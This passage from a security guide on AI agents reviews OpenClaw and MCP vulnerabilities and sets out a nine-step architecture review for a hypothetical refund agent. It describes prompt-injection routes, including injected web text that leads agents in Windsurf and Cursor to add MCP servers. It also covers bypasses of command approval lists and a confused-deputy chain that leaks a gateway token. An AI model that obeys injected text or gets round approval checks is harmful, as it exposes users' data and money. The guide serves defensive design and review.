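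Telegram needed more work because many owners had already listed people by username, and the repair would have locked those people out. The developers added a command that looks up the numeric identifier behind each Telegram username and writes it into the allowlist. If a stranger has already claimed a username, the command gives that stranger lasting access, so owners should check the entries by hand.

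The other advisories of this type cover platforms including Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. The platforms' documentation explains which fields are permanent, but the adapters' developers, working separately, kept choosing readable names instead. Taint analysis would not have helped, because a taint rule counts a comparison with an allowlist as a guard. Policy mining might have treated accepting names as OpenClaw's policy, since so many adapters did it. But after the first advisory, a simple rule that searched for display names in permission checks could have found many of the other flaws. Writing that rule would have required knowing which fields users can change on each platform.

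Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single identity check shared by all the adapters, and argue that it would have prevented all 13 vulnerabilities. It would have done so only if its developer had chosen the right field to check. A shared check that accepted names would have made every adapter vulnerable. The main advantage of a shared check is that there would have been only one function to review and repair.

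#### Repairing flaw 5

The refund agent can recognise staff only by the comparison with the display name, so if the shop deletes that check, it has to choose a replacement.

The sender's email address is better than the name, but an attacker can forge that too unless the shop's mail system verifies where each message came from. Ten more of OpenClaw's February advisories concerned a similar problem, in which adapters accepted messages without properly verifying that the platform had sent them. Without that verification, even a permanent identifier does not show who sent a message. In one case, the documentation offered a way to skip the verification and described it only as "less secure".

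The shop's safest choice is to accept staff requests only through a page that requires a company login. It can then write down the rule that an email never gives its sender staff authority. That rule makes a dynamic test easy to write. A tester sends an email under a manager's name from an outside account, and the agent fails if it treats the sender as staff.

### Recognising a command by its text

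An OpenClaw owner can approve some commands in advance. Before running a command, OpenClaw analyses its text and compares it with the approved list. This check assumes that the text shows what the computer will do. Between 22 and 24 February 2026, the developers fixed three flaws that allowed commands to bypass the check.

- **Line breaks.** A shell joins two lines if the first ends in a backslash. OpenClaw's analysis did not handle this the way a shell does, so an attacker could use a line break to hide one command inside another.
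- **Programs that contain other programs.** BusyBox packs many Unix tools, including a shell, into a single file. If the owner gave lasting approval to one shell command run through BusyBox, OpenClaw stored the approval for BusyBox as a whole. Any other command could then run through it without approval.
- **Abbreviated options.** The sorting tool `sort` has an option that makes it start another program. OpenClaw blocked the option's full name, but `sort` also accepts shortened forms of it.

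Suwansathit and colleagues attribute all three to one design flaw, the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify it. The developers treated them as separate bugs and fixed each in its own code change. The advisory counts are consistent with either view. Advisories about command rules rose from 46 in February to 77 in April, as expected if the assumption kept producing new bypasses. But more researchers were also looking for flaws by then, and their share of all advisories fell from 24% to 16%.

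The BusyBox repair is better evidence of a design flaw. OpenClaw already recognised a few programs that are used to start other programs, but it had no way of handling one like BusyBox, which contains many tools, so the developers had to write a new module.

The study suggests running approved programs directly, without a shell, which is also the usual fix for flaw 1. That would have stopped the line-break trick but not the other two, because BusyBox and `sort` interpret their own arguments with or without a shell. A team that lets an agent run commands should therefore also limit which files and networks those commands can reach.

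The same assumption failed in Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers knew that outsiders might try to run commands through it, so they permitted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. One of the permitted programs has an option that runs whatever command follows it. OX Security, which sells security tools, describes in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* how it used that option to get past both measures in one step.

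### Three weaknesses and a confused deputy

Most of OpenClaw's parts communicate through the gateway. Programs connecting to the gateway identify themselves with a token, a secret string that works like a password. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three weaknesses that together let an attacker take over the user's computer.

1. **The address.** The code that sends messages through the gateway accepted any gateway address its caller supplied. The developers relied on callers to supply the real one.

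2. **The token.** The agent's tools accepted an address in the same way, so the model could request a tool call that named an attacker's server. OpenClaw would then connect to that server and send its token during the opening exchange.

3. **The approvals.** With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway as an operator and add to the list of approved commands. OpenClaw would then run the attacker's command with the user's full privileges.

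When OpenClaw sends its token to the attacker, it acts as a confused deputy, a component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. OpenClaw is entitled to use the token, so an attacker who has no token only has to choose where OpenClaw sends it. An ordinary permission check does not prevent this, because it tests whether the component may act, not who prompted the action.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security guidance warns of another confused deputy. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens for an outside service, such as a file store. If a user has already allowed such a server to use the service, a malicious program may be able to get access through the server without the user agreeing again.

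To carry out the OpenClaw attack, an attacker first had to get the model to request the tool call, for instance by prompt injection, and later needed a network connection to the gateway. Suwansathit and colleagues count three advisories of moderate or high severity, but their references list only two, which cover three code changes.

A scanner could have found the part of this chain that is server-side request forgery, a well-known type of vulnerability in which an attacker chooses the address a program contacts. On 20 OpenClaw advisories of this type, the ClawAudit rules raised Semgrep's recall from 25% to 75% and CodeQL's from 10% to 80%. CodeQL's standard query for this vulnerability was one of the 21 that did not finish on the full OpenClaw code.

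The weakness in the approvals is harder to express as a general rule. OpenClaw's developers had explicitly included changes to the approved list among the commands an operator could send through the gateway, so the code followed the design. A reviewer might well question whether someone who may run approved commands should also be able to decide which commands are approved. A scanner has no basis for flagging this unless somebody has already decided that the two permissions should be separate.

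Severity ratings can also hide such a chain. Scanners usually rate each finding separately, so a team that fixes the most severe findings first may leave several moderate ones that are worse in combination.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind are hard to stop by repairing one layer at a time, and recommend a single policy check that considers the whole request, including who started it. Their example only weakly supports the first claim, because the developers repaired the three layers separately, and keeping the token from leaving would alone have broken this route. A single check may still be worthwhile against chains that nobody has found yet, but the study does not test one.

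### When data becomes an instruction

Any text in a model's context can act as an instruction, which developers easily forget when they add text purely for information. Four OpenClaw advisories describe this mistake. OpenClaw placed Slack channel details, headers from an error log, the names of linked resources, and folder names in the model's context. These would be harmless labels in a conventional program, but in OpenClaw anyone who could write one could try to give the agent orders.

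Another advisory concerns messages between agents. OpenClaw can run several sessions at once, and an agent in one can message an agent in another. Model providers require a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had written them. An attacker who had misled one agent could therefore give orders to others with the user's apparent authority.

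The fix records where each message came from. OpenClaw now adds a short note to messages from other sessions, which helps only if the model takes the note into account. OpenClaw also leaves these messages out when it builds the agent's memory, which is more dependable because ordinary code does this regardless of what the model does.

OX Security found a more direct route from data to a command in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent can edit the configuration file that lists the MCP servers Windsurf should start. In the attack, a user visits a malicious website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf contacts the site, it receives different content containing an instruction for the agent. The agent adds an entry to the configuration file, and Windsurf immediately runs the command in that entry.

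The attack turned data into instructions twice, first when the model followed text from a web page and then when the operating system executed text from a configuration file. OX Security calls the attack "zero-click", which overstates it somewhat because the user has to visit the site and copy the prompt. But the user did not have to approve the change to the file. On 1 May 2026, the VentureBeat article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* still listed the problem as reported, with no confirmed fix.

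The code editor Cursor had a similar weakness, according to an analysis of MCP by the security company Cantina. Injected text could lead Cursor's agent to add an MCP server to the configuration. This too is a confused deputy, since the agent had permission to write to the configuration files and the attacker had no access to them. Cursor responded by requiring approval before the agent could write to those files, though an attacker may still be able to mislead the model.

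### The dispute over how MCP starts a server

The attacks on Windsurf and Cursor both end by using a feature that the makers of MCP regard as working correctly. An agent can start an MCP server on its own computer and exchange text with it through standard input and output (stdio). To start the server, the MCP library runs a command from the agent's configuration. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the library reports an error, but only after the command has run.

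OX Security reported this to Anthropic, which created MCP, in January 2026 and published its findings on 15 April. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes it as "an architectural design decision" rather than "a traditional coding error", and says that every developer who uses the official libraries inherits it. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and lists ten vulnerabilities in products built on MCP, three of them marked as patched.

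The figure of 200,000 servers is much less certain. According to VentureBeat, OX Security extrapolated it from about 7,000 servers found on public addresses. Also, a stdio server is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command.

#### What Anthropic and the MCP project have said

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's only on-the-record comment is the word "expected", and the rest of its position comes from OX Security's account. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing tool, quotes a longer reply in which Anthropic says it believes "this design does represent a secure default". Nine days after OX Security first made contact, Anthropic updated MCP's security guidance to advise caution with stdio, but it did not change how the libraries work.

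Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that Anthropic donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, so the standard no longer formally belongs to one company. According to the MCP project's *Security Policy*, a malicious server can already run any code because the user has started it, and the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". Cantina quotes a plainer statement from the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The policy mainly concerns how the client and server interact after launch, whereas OX Security objects to how easily an outsider can choose what to launch.

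#### Whose job it is to protect the configuration

VentureBeat sets out the argument for leaving the feature unchanged. The configuration file belongs to whoever controls the computer, and anyone who can change it is already entitled to run commands there, so running the command in the file gives that person no new power. The feature exists to start arbitrary local programs, so restricting it would either break it or move the attack into whatever program it starts.

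OX Security's main reply is that this relies on too many people getting it right. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it says that MCP places "the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". For example, LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let visitors add an MCP server from its settings page without logging in, and OX Security found 915 installations on the public internet. The feature assumes that anyone who can change the configuration is entitled to run commands on the computer, which was false for these visitors.

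So both parties would consider LangFlow insecure, but they disagree about who should have secured it. Other companies have mostly taken Anthropic's side. In the replies that flyingpenguin quotes, LangChain, which makes a popular agent framework, holds the application's author responsible for checking untrusted input. The reply from FastMCP, another library for building on MCP, says the behaviour is not a vulnerability.

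Some of OX Security's proposed changes would help more than others. One would have the libraries permit only commands on an approved list, but OX Security itself bypassed such a list in Flowise. It would be safer to let users choose only from complete commands that the developer wrote in advance, because then no text from a user would run. OX Security also suggests a setting that developers must switch on before a program can launch arbitrary commands. An attacker could still exploit a program with the setting on, but developers would at least learn of the danger, and reviewers could search the code for the setting.

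#### Who decides that it is a flaw

A scanner cannot settle this dispute by examining the launch code, because the same code can be harmless in one product and let strangers take over another, depending on who can write the configuration. Who should keep strangers from writing it is a policy question, and several parties have answered it for their own purposes.

The maintainers of the official MCP libraries decide what counts as a vulnerability in them. OX Security's ten entries all name products built on MCP, such as LiteLLM, rather than the libraries. A dependency scanner that uses those entries can warn a team about an old version of LiteLLM, but not about the team's own code passing a stranger's text to the launch feature. Scanner makers can still report as a flaw what the maintainers consider the application's responsibility. OX Security, for example, now searches its customers' code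 for user input that reaches the launch command.

The MCP project has also changed its rules. Some applications that let users install a local server with one click could run the server's command without showing it to them. Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, a proposal to amend the standard, acknowledges that the specification did not address this. Cantina reports that such applications must now show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and obtain the user's approval. An application that runs the command silently therefore no longer complies with the standard, even if its code has not changed.

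A team releasing an agent also has to decide whom to trust with the agent's configuration. The refund shop could rule that only the people who deploy the agent may choose which servers it starts, and remove the agent's permission to edit the configuration file. Its reviewers could then check the file's permissions against that rule, whatever the MCP maintainers decide about the libraries.

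## How to review an agent's architecture

The rule about who may edit the refund agent's configuration settles one trust assumption. In an architecture review, reviewers look for the others in a fixed order so that they are less likely to miss any. The nine steps below combine several published methods. Reviewers need the design documents, someone who knows the code, and someone who can say which losses the shop could not accept.

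### Step 1: List the assets and the unacceptable outcomes

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat-modelling method for agents that starts with harm to the business and works back to possible attacks. For each asset, reviewers ask its owner how bad it would be if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable. The owner rates the harm low, moderate or high, based on the size of the loss and how hard it would be to recover.

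The refund shop might list these outcomes:

- A stranger obtains another customer's order history (high, because the shop can't take the data back).
- Customers receive fraudulent emails from the shop's own address (high).
- The shop pays refunds it does not owe (moderate, because the payments show up in its accounts).
- The agent stops answering for a day (low, because staff can answer the emails).

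The list should cover accidents as well as attacks. Van hamme and colleagues recommend this for every agent that acts without confirmation, because a model can make a damaging mistake with no attacker involved.

### Step 2: Draw the data flows

A data-flow diagram shows the people, programs and data stores in a system, with an arrow for each movement of data. In text form, the refund agent's main flows are:

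```
shop            -- instructions ---------> context
skill's author  -- skill text -----------> context
any stranger    -- email, PDF -----------> context
order server    -- tool list, records ---> context
context         -- all of the text ------> model
model           -- order number ---------> order server
model           -- address, message -----> send-mail tool --> outside world
model           -- refund, summary ------> approval screen --> payment system
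```

Reviewers should compare the diagram with the running agent, because any flow missing from the diagram will also be missing from every later step. Channels that are not tools are easy to overlook. In the OpenClaw installation that Van hamme and colleagues analyse, Telegram automatically fetches any image whose address appears in the agent's reply. An attacker could get the model to put customer data into such an address, and the data would reach the attacker's server without anyone clicking a link. The refund agent's approval screen has the same problem if it loads images from addresses in the model's summary.

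### Step 3: Record who can write each text

For every arrow into the context, the reviewers write down everyone who can change the text, even indirectly. The shop writes its own instructions, the skill's author writes the skill, whoever runs the order server writes the tool descriptions, and anyone can write an email. The sender of a PDF may not be its author, so an honest customer can unknowingly deliver a stranger's instructions. Customers also type the names and delivery notes in order records, even though those records look like the shop's own data.

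If the shop later gives the agent a memory, the memory belongs on the list too. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of an attacker who plants a false refund policy in a memory shared by several customer-service agents.

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a conference talk from the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler gives a rule for using this list. A model deserves only as much trust as the least trusted text it has received. By this rule, the refund agent's model deserves no more trust than a stranger's email. The same limit applies to anything downstream of the model, including its summaries and any second model that checks them.

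### Step 4: List each tool's permissions and identity

Next, the reviewers compare the permissions each tool's account has with the permissions a single request needs. They should read the actual permission settings, because the source code seldom contains them.

| Tool | Account it uses | What the account can do | What one request needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | The agent's database account | Read every customer's orders | Read one customer's orders |
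| Refund | The shop's payment account | Refund any order, after approval | Refund one order, up to the price paid |
| Send-mail | The support mailbox | Write to any address | Answer the customer who wrote |
| Attachment converter | The agent's operating-system account | Run programs and use the network | Turn one file into text |

The first row shows flaw 6, the lookup account. The table also shows three gaps that were not among the planted flaws. For example, the converter doesn't need network access, and removing that access would limit the damage from flaws 1 and 2.

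### Step 5: Mark the trust boundaries and ask three questions

A trust boundary lies wherever an arrow in an architecture diagram connects parts that different people control or that have different permissions. Zhang and colleagues drew such a diagram of OpenClaw before writing their ClawAudit rules. They found three main boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools and skills, and where it contacts the network. At each, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component mediates between the two.

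| Boundary in the refund agent | Attacker-controlled data | Privileged operation | Component in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and PDF to context | Any wording at all | The model chooses tool calls | None that can separate data from instructions |
| Model to order lookup | The order number | Reading any customer's order | None that knows who sent the email |
| Model to send-mail | The address and the message | Sending data out of the shop | None |
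| Model to approval screen | The refund request and the summary | Moving money | An employee who sees only the summary |

The second row shows flaw 6 again and why a login on the order server would not fix it. A login (the repair for flaw 4) would let the server confirm that the agent was calling, but the agent is allowed to read every order. Zhang and colleagues phrase the check at this kind of boundary as whether the caller may use the function, and the agent passes that check. Reviewers find the flaw only if they ask about the customer the agent is calling for.

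The first three rows together show flaw 7, the combination. The agent reads a stranger's words, retrieves someone else's order, and sends a message, with only the model connecting these steps. The fourth row shows flaw 8. An employee is there to check the model, but the employee's only information comes from the model.

### Step 6: List the threats

#### STRIDE on one boundary

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist named after six categories of threat. Reviewers go through all six at each boundary. Where an email enters the refund agent, they might find the following.

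- **Spoofing**, or pretending to be someone else. A stranger uses a manager's display name (flaw 5).
- **Tampering**, or unauthorised alteration. Text in a PDF changes what the model does, or a file name changes the converter's command (flaw 1).
- **Repudiation**, or denying an action. A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the log shows only that the agent requested it.
- **Information disclosure.** The reply contains another customer's order (flaws 6 and 7).
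- **Denial of service.** Someone sends thousands of long PDFs, and real customers wait while the agent reads them.
- **Elevation of privilege.** A person who may see only their own orders gains the agent's access to everyone's (flaw 6).

Zhang and colleagues left out repudiation and most denial of service because they were designing a scanner for source code. An architecture review isn't limited to source code, so it should cover all six threat categories.

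STRIDE is awkward to apply to agents because each box on a conventional diagram has one role. As Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* points out, an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and it may be a trusted insider in one process and a hostile outsider in another. For the refund agent, it helps to draw the context and the model separately, as in step 2, and go through the STRIDE categories for each.

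#### What MAESTRO and OWASP add

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE omits threats specific to machine learning and to agents that work together. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides a system into seven layers: the model, data operations, the agent framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Reviewers look for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and alters the agent's stored data, which corrupts the next version of the model when it is trained on that data.

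For the refund agent, the monitoring layer is the most useful addition. Its logs may contain full emails and order records, so anyone who can read them can see data that the shop protects elsewhere. The training threats matter less because the shop does not train its model.

Leath and Huang (2026) built MAESTRO's layers into a scanner called TITO, described in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. On a sample agent with five kinds of tool, it listed 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. It also traced how a user's message could influence the model, reach a shell command and then persist in the agent's memory, which is more informative than separate warnings about each part. However, they report that every agent with tools has critical findings, so a critical rating does not distinguish safer agents from more dangerous ones. The scanner also produced 204 recommendations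 for a moderately complex agent, too many to act on without ranking them. The layers are not entirely clear-cut, since the post puts tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and in layer 4 in another.

OWASP lists 17 threats and gives six questions for deciding which apply: does the agent choose its own steps, rely on memory, use tools, rely on authentication, need human involvement, or work with other agents? The refund agent has no memory and works alone, so its reviewers can skip the threats tied to those two questions. One of OWASP's worked examples is a similar agent that handles employees' expense claims. In one attack, a doctored invoice makes the agent email customer records to an outsider. In another, the attacker triggers thousands of minor approval requests, and the tired staff approve a fraudulent one. The second attack also threatens the refund agent, and the three questions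 in step 5 would probably not have revealed it.

These lists do not show how often each attack happens, though OWASP (2025) connects entries in its shorter top-ten list to real incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that the known threats go well beyond those researchers have tested. In the 22 attack studies they examined closely, most of the evidence concerned prompts, memory and tools in single agents. Attacks on the people who supervise agents, which matter for flaw 8, received less attention.

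#### Treating the model as an attacker

In Brauchler's method, reviewers imagine replacing the model with a hostile person who has the same tools, and ask what that person could do. This requires less guessing about how an injection might be worded. In the refund agent, that person could read any order, mail it anywhere, and write a persuasive summary for a refund that nobody is owed. Reviewers can find flaws 6, 7 and 8 this way within minutes. The exercise also covers innocent mistakes, because a hostile person could deliberately do anything a confused model could do by accident.

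Making the replacement in every case would be too pessimistic for a model that reads only trusted text, so Brauchler also suggests making it only when a model receives untrusted data. Neither version indicates how likely an attack is.

To find out who could carry out such an attack, Brauchler builds a matrix that pairs every source of text with every sink (a place where the model's output has an effect). The refund agent's matrix might look like this.

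| Source and who can write it | Order lookup | Refund tool | Send-mail tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, by any stranger | Reads another customer's order | Requests an unearned refund | Sends the order to the stranger |
| PDF, by whoever made it | Reads the sender's other orders | Refunds the wrong order | Sends the orders to an address in the PDF |
| Skill, by its author | Reads orders in every conversation | Favours store credit over refunds | Copies every reply to the author |
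| Delivery note, by the customer who placed the order | Reads further orders when staff or the agent open this one | Raises the amount | Adds a fraudulent link to the reply |

Some cells in Brauchler's example are empty because an attack can't get from that source to that sink. This matrix has no empty cells because every source shares one context with every tool, which is another form of flaw 7. The number of cells a new design empties is a good measure of whether it is better.

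#### A quick test, and what it misses

A team with five minutes can ask whether the agent combines untrusted input, private data and communication with the outside world. If it does, an outsider may be able to send instructions in and get private data out. Removing any one of the three breaks that route. The refund agent has all three, which is flaw 7. Meta's Rule of Two widens the third item to include any ability to change things.

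An agent can pass both versions of the test and still be unsafe. Suppose the shop builds a smaller agent that reads complaints and issues refunds but can't see private records or send messages. It passes because it has only two of the three items, untrusted input and the power to change something. A stranger could still write a complaint that tricks it into issuing a refund.

Van hamme and colleagues describe a case with no attacker. A developer asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model writes a valid database command but leaves out the payment condition, so it also cancels paid bookings. Customers receive cancellation notices, and another program starts issuing refunds. This test is therefore useful for finding agents that need urgent attention, but an agent that passes still needs the review.

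### Step 7: Rank the threats

MATRA ranks threats with attack trees. The root of each tree is one of the unacceptable outcomes from step 1. The levels below it list, in order, the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for each objective, and the vectors, which are the specific places in this system where a technique could work.

The tree below is for the refund agent. MATRA uses the levels low, moderate and high, but this tree uses invented percentages to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds in one attempt, given that the earlier steps have worked.

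```
A stranger obtains another customer's order      (all three needed)
|
|-- The model follows the stranger's text        (either is enough)
|     |-- text in the email                       10%
|     '-- text in the PDF                         20%
|
|-- The lookup returns another customer's order  100%
|
'-- The order leaves the shop                    (either is enough)
      |-- in the reply to the stranger            90%
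      '-- in an image address on the
          approval screen                         30%
```

An attacker who takes the best route succeeds with probability 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90, or 18%. MATRA uses a simpler rule that works with levels. It takes the highest value within each objective, since the attacker will choose the easiest way, and then the lowest of those values, since all the objectives have to succeed. That gives 20% here. Reviewers should also look at other routes. If an attacker puts text in both the email and the PDF, and the two work independently, the chance that at least one misleads the model is 28%.

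The tree shows which repair helps most. A filter that halves each injection's success rate lowers the best route's from 18% to 9%. Limiting the lookup to the customer's own orders might lower the middle step's success rate from 100% to 1%, and the best route's to 0.18%. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 86% with no repair, 61% with the filter and about 2% with the limited lookup.

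#### MATRA's results on OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues applied MATRA to a case in which a developer runs an online booking platform and lets OpenClaw answer support emails. They listed nine unacceptable outcomes and rated eight of them high-impact. For each attack vector, they judged whether the attacker had the necessary skill and whether existing protections would stop the attack. They then combined likelihood and impact into a score from 1 to 9.

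| Outcome | Cause | Score by default | Score after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 with an isolated container; 3 with limits on email recipients and web addresses |
| Heavy queries stop the platform | Competitor | 9 | 3 with limits on queries |
| Booking records become corrupted | Accident | 6 | 3 with read-only database access |

The container blocked network access only for commands that ran inside it, so it did not lower the first score. The email tool and the Telegram client that fetched images ran outside it. The researchers conclude that each route to the network needs its own control, which seems right for the refund agent as well.

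The scores are expert judgments, and nobody ran the attacks. The drop from 9 to 3 for leaked records looks optimistic because it relies on a list of permitted email recipients. The attacker is a customer, and the agent has to email customers, so any list that allowed normal support would probably include the attacker's address. The refund shop has the same problem, so it should limit what the agent can read before limiting where it can write.

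The score for accidental corruption is also questionable. In their impact table, the researchers rate this harm as moderate when it is accidental and high when it is deliberate, but they used the high rating to calculate this score. With the moderate rating, the default score would be 4. Read-only access would also prevent the agent from cancelling the bookings that the developer asked it to cancel. The alternative they mention, having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, would still let the agent cancel bookings but would take up the developer's time.

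For the refund agent, the same reasoning puts flaws 6 and 7 first, because together they make a high-impact outcome easy to reach. Flaw 8 comes next because its likely result is an unearned refund, which the shop rated moderate.

### Step 8: Change the design

#### Acting with the customer's permissions

The most direct repair for flaw 6 is to give the lookup only the permissions of the customer whose request the agent is handling. Brauchler recommends that ordinary code attach the user's identity to each tool call, or route the call through the user's own session, and that the model never see the login details. In the refund agent, that might look like this:

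```
customer = ticket.verified_customer
order = find_order(number_from_model, owner = customer)
```

An injected email can still change the order number, but the lookup returns nothing unless the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket.

The main drawback is that the shop has to know who that customer is. An email doesn't come with a login session, and a display name doesn't prove who sent it (flaw 5), so customers may have to open a ticket from their account. People who bought as guests, or who write on behalf of a relative, will need help from a member of staff. The agent also can no longer do tasks that involve several customers, such as noticing that twenty people received headphones from the same faulty batch. A malicious PDF can still lead the agent to misuse the records of the customer who forwarded it.

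#### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
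|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
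| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the second model's answer |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The agent drops the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before that |

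The fifth pattern is the basis of CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues. In the dual-model pattern, ordinary code stores the second model's answers under names such as `$ADDRESS`. The model with tools can address an email to `$ADDRESS`, but the address itself is never in its input, so text hidden in the address can't act as an instruction.

Plan-then-execute protects against the data an agent reads, but not against the request itself, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. For the refund agent, the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. If the model planned its steps after reading the email, the attacker would help to write the plan. The shop should therefore write the plan itself, which is feasible because refunds follow a routine:

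1. Ordinary code identifies the customer and fetches that customer's orders.
2. A model with no tools reads the email and the PDF. It fills in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "never arrived".
3. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the amount is no more than the price paid.
4. An employee approves or rejects the refund.
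5. The customer receives a standard reply with the details filled in.

Text from strangers no longer reaches any part of the system that can call a tool, which removes flaw 7. A customer can still lie about broken headphones, but that risk existed before agents. The drawback is that staff have to handle any complaint that does not fit the form, and replies will be less personal.

Experiments on similar designs are encouraging but limited. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) took 649 attacks that had worked on a single OpenClaw agent and replayed them against a pair of agents, one that read the text and one that acted. Two attacks succeeded. With a single agent and the text converted to a structured format, 92 succeeded, and with both measures together none did. Separation was clearly the more effective measure. But the attacks were fixed and had been selected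 because they defeated the single agent, so an attacker who adapted to the new design might do better.

*CapLite* (2026) describes a defence for agents built on small language models and shows how a defence can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. One component, the Mediator, prevents text that the agent has read from filling in sensitive parts of a tool call. Agents completed 25.6% of ordinary tasks with the Mediator and 31.2% without it, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when it was removed. In another variant, the planner could add further changes after reading outside data, and 53 attacks succeeded.

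In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and protections but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure, in this sense, if it leaks nothing that the copy would not also leak. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

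The timing of tool removal matters because if the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing its send-mail tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret. But removing the tool would stop the refund agent from answering a customer after reading the complaint. Dongol notes that an agent would also count as secure if all its calls were blocked, so a team has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

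The proof does not cover the refund agent as the shop first built it, because there the model chooses every call and there is no plan to compare with. It also does not cover harmful actions that leak nothing, such as an unearned refund. In the dual-model pattern, if the shop passes private data to the model that reads strangers' text, an injection can put that data into the answer, which may later leave the shop. In the plan above, the reading model should therefore receive the email and the PDF, but not the order records.

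#### Tracking where data came from

Some designs keep the model flexible and label the data instead. According to Dongol, the FIDES system labels content by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. In the refund agent, ordinary code could label an order "private to customer 1182" and an email "written by a stranger". Before the send-mail tool ran, the code would check that every private label on the message matched the recipient.

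It is hard to know which labels a model's output should carry, because any text the model has read may have shaped it. The safe choice is to give the output the labels of all those texts. After a few steps, nearly everything is labeled both untrusted and private, so the agent can't send anything. For the same reason, static analysis raises many false alarms when it treats every model output as tainted.

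The shop also has to write a policy for each tool, including its exceptions. A rule that keeps strangers' text out of the order lookup would block every request, because the order number comes from the customer's email. The shop would have to allow order numbers through and rely on the ownership check. The fixed plan is simpler for a routine job like refunds, while labels are more attractive when an assistant's tasks can't be listed in advance.

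#### Approval screens built from the actual action

The repair for flaw 8 is to have ordinary code build the approval screen from the request that the payment system will receive. The employee would see the order, the price paid, the refund amount, the account that will receive the money, and the customer's original message. Otherwise the screen can misstate the action, as in Brauchler's example, where a user approves what looks like a friend request and the approval runs a tool that transfers funds.

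The approval must also apply only to that exact request. Dongol analyses an agent in which a user's approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. An injection can use that approval to send private data instead of the reply the user meant to approve. If the approval covers only the exact contents, the private data isn't sent. An attacker who can time the messages precisely may still learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply, but this leak is very small. The refund agent's code should store the request when it appears on the screen, execute that stored copy, and discard the approval if anything changes.

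To reduce fatigue among the people who approve an agent's decisions, OWASP's guidance recommends AI-written summaries that explain those decisions. A team that follows this advice could introduce flaw 8 if it shows approvers the summary instead of the actual request. Showing both is harmless. Having a different model write the summary does not solve the problem if that model reads the same email.

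Accurate approval screens take longer to read. If the shop handles 400 refunds a day and each takes a minute to check, someone must spend nearly seven hours a day checking them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and OWASP suggests automating low-risk approvals. The shop could pay refunds under $20 without human approval, but an attacker could request many $19 refunds. It would therefore also need a limit per customer and per day.

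### Step 9: Record the remaining assumptions

Every design relies on assumptions that its builders have not proved. The reviewers record each assumption, the name of someone who can confirm it, and the change that would make it false. For the redesigned refund agent, the record might include the following.

| Assumption | Who can confirm it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket system identifies the customer correctly | The owner of the login system | The shop starts accepting tickets by email |
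| The model that reads emails has no tools | The lead developer | Someone gives it a web search |
| The payment system executes only the stored request | The payments team | A new feature issues refunds by another route |
| Employees compare each refund with the original complaint | The support manager | The number of refunds doubles |

An assumption that nobody can confirm goes back to step 6 as a threat. Reviewers also overlook some threats, so the record should name the boundaries they examined and the methods they used. A later reviewer can then start with the parts nobody has checked.

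## How much human and AI reviewers find

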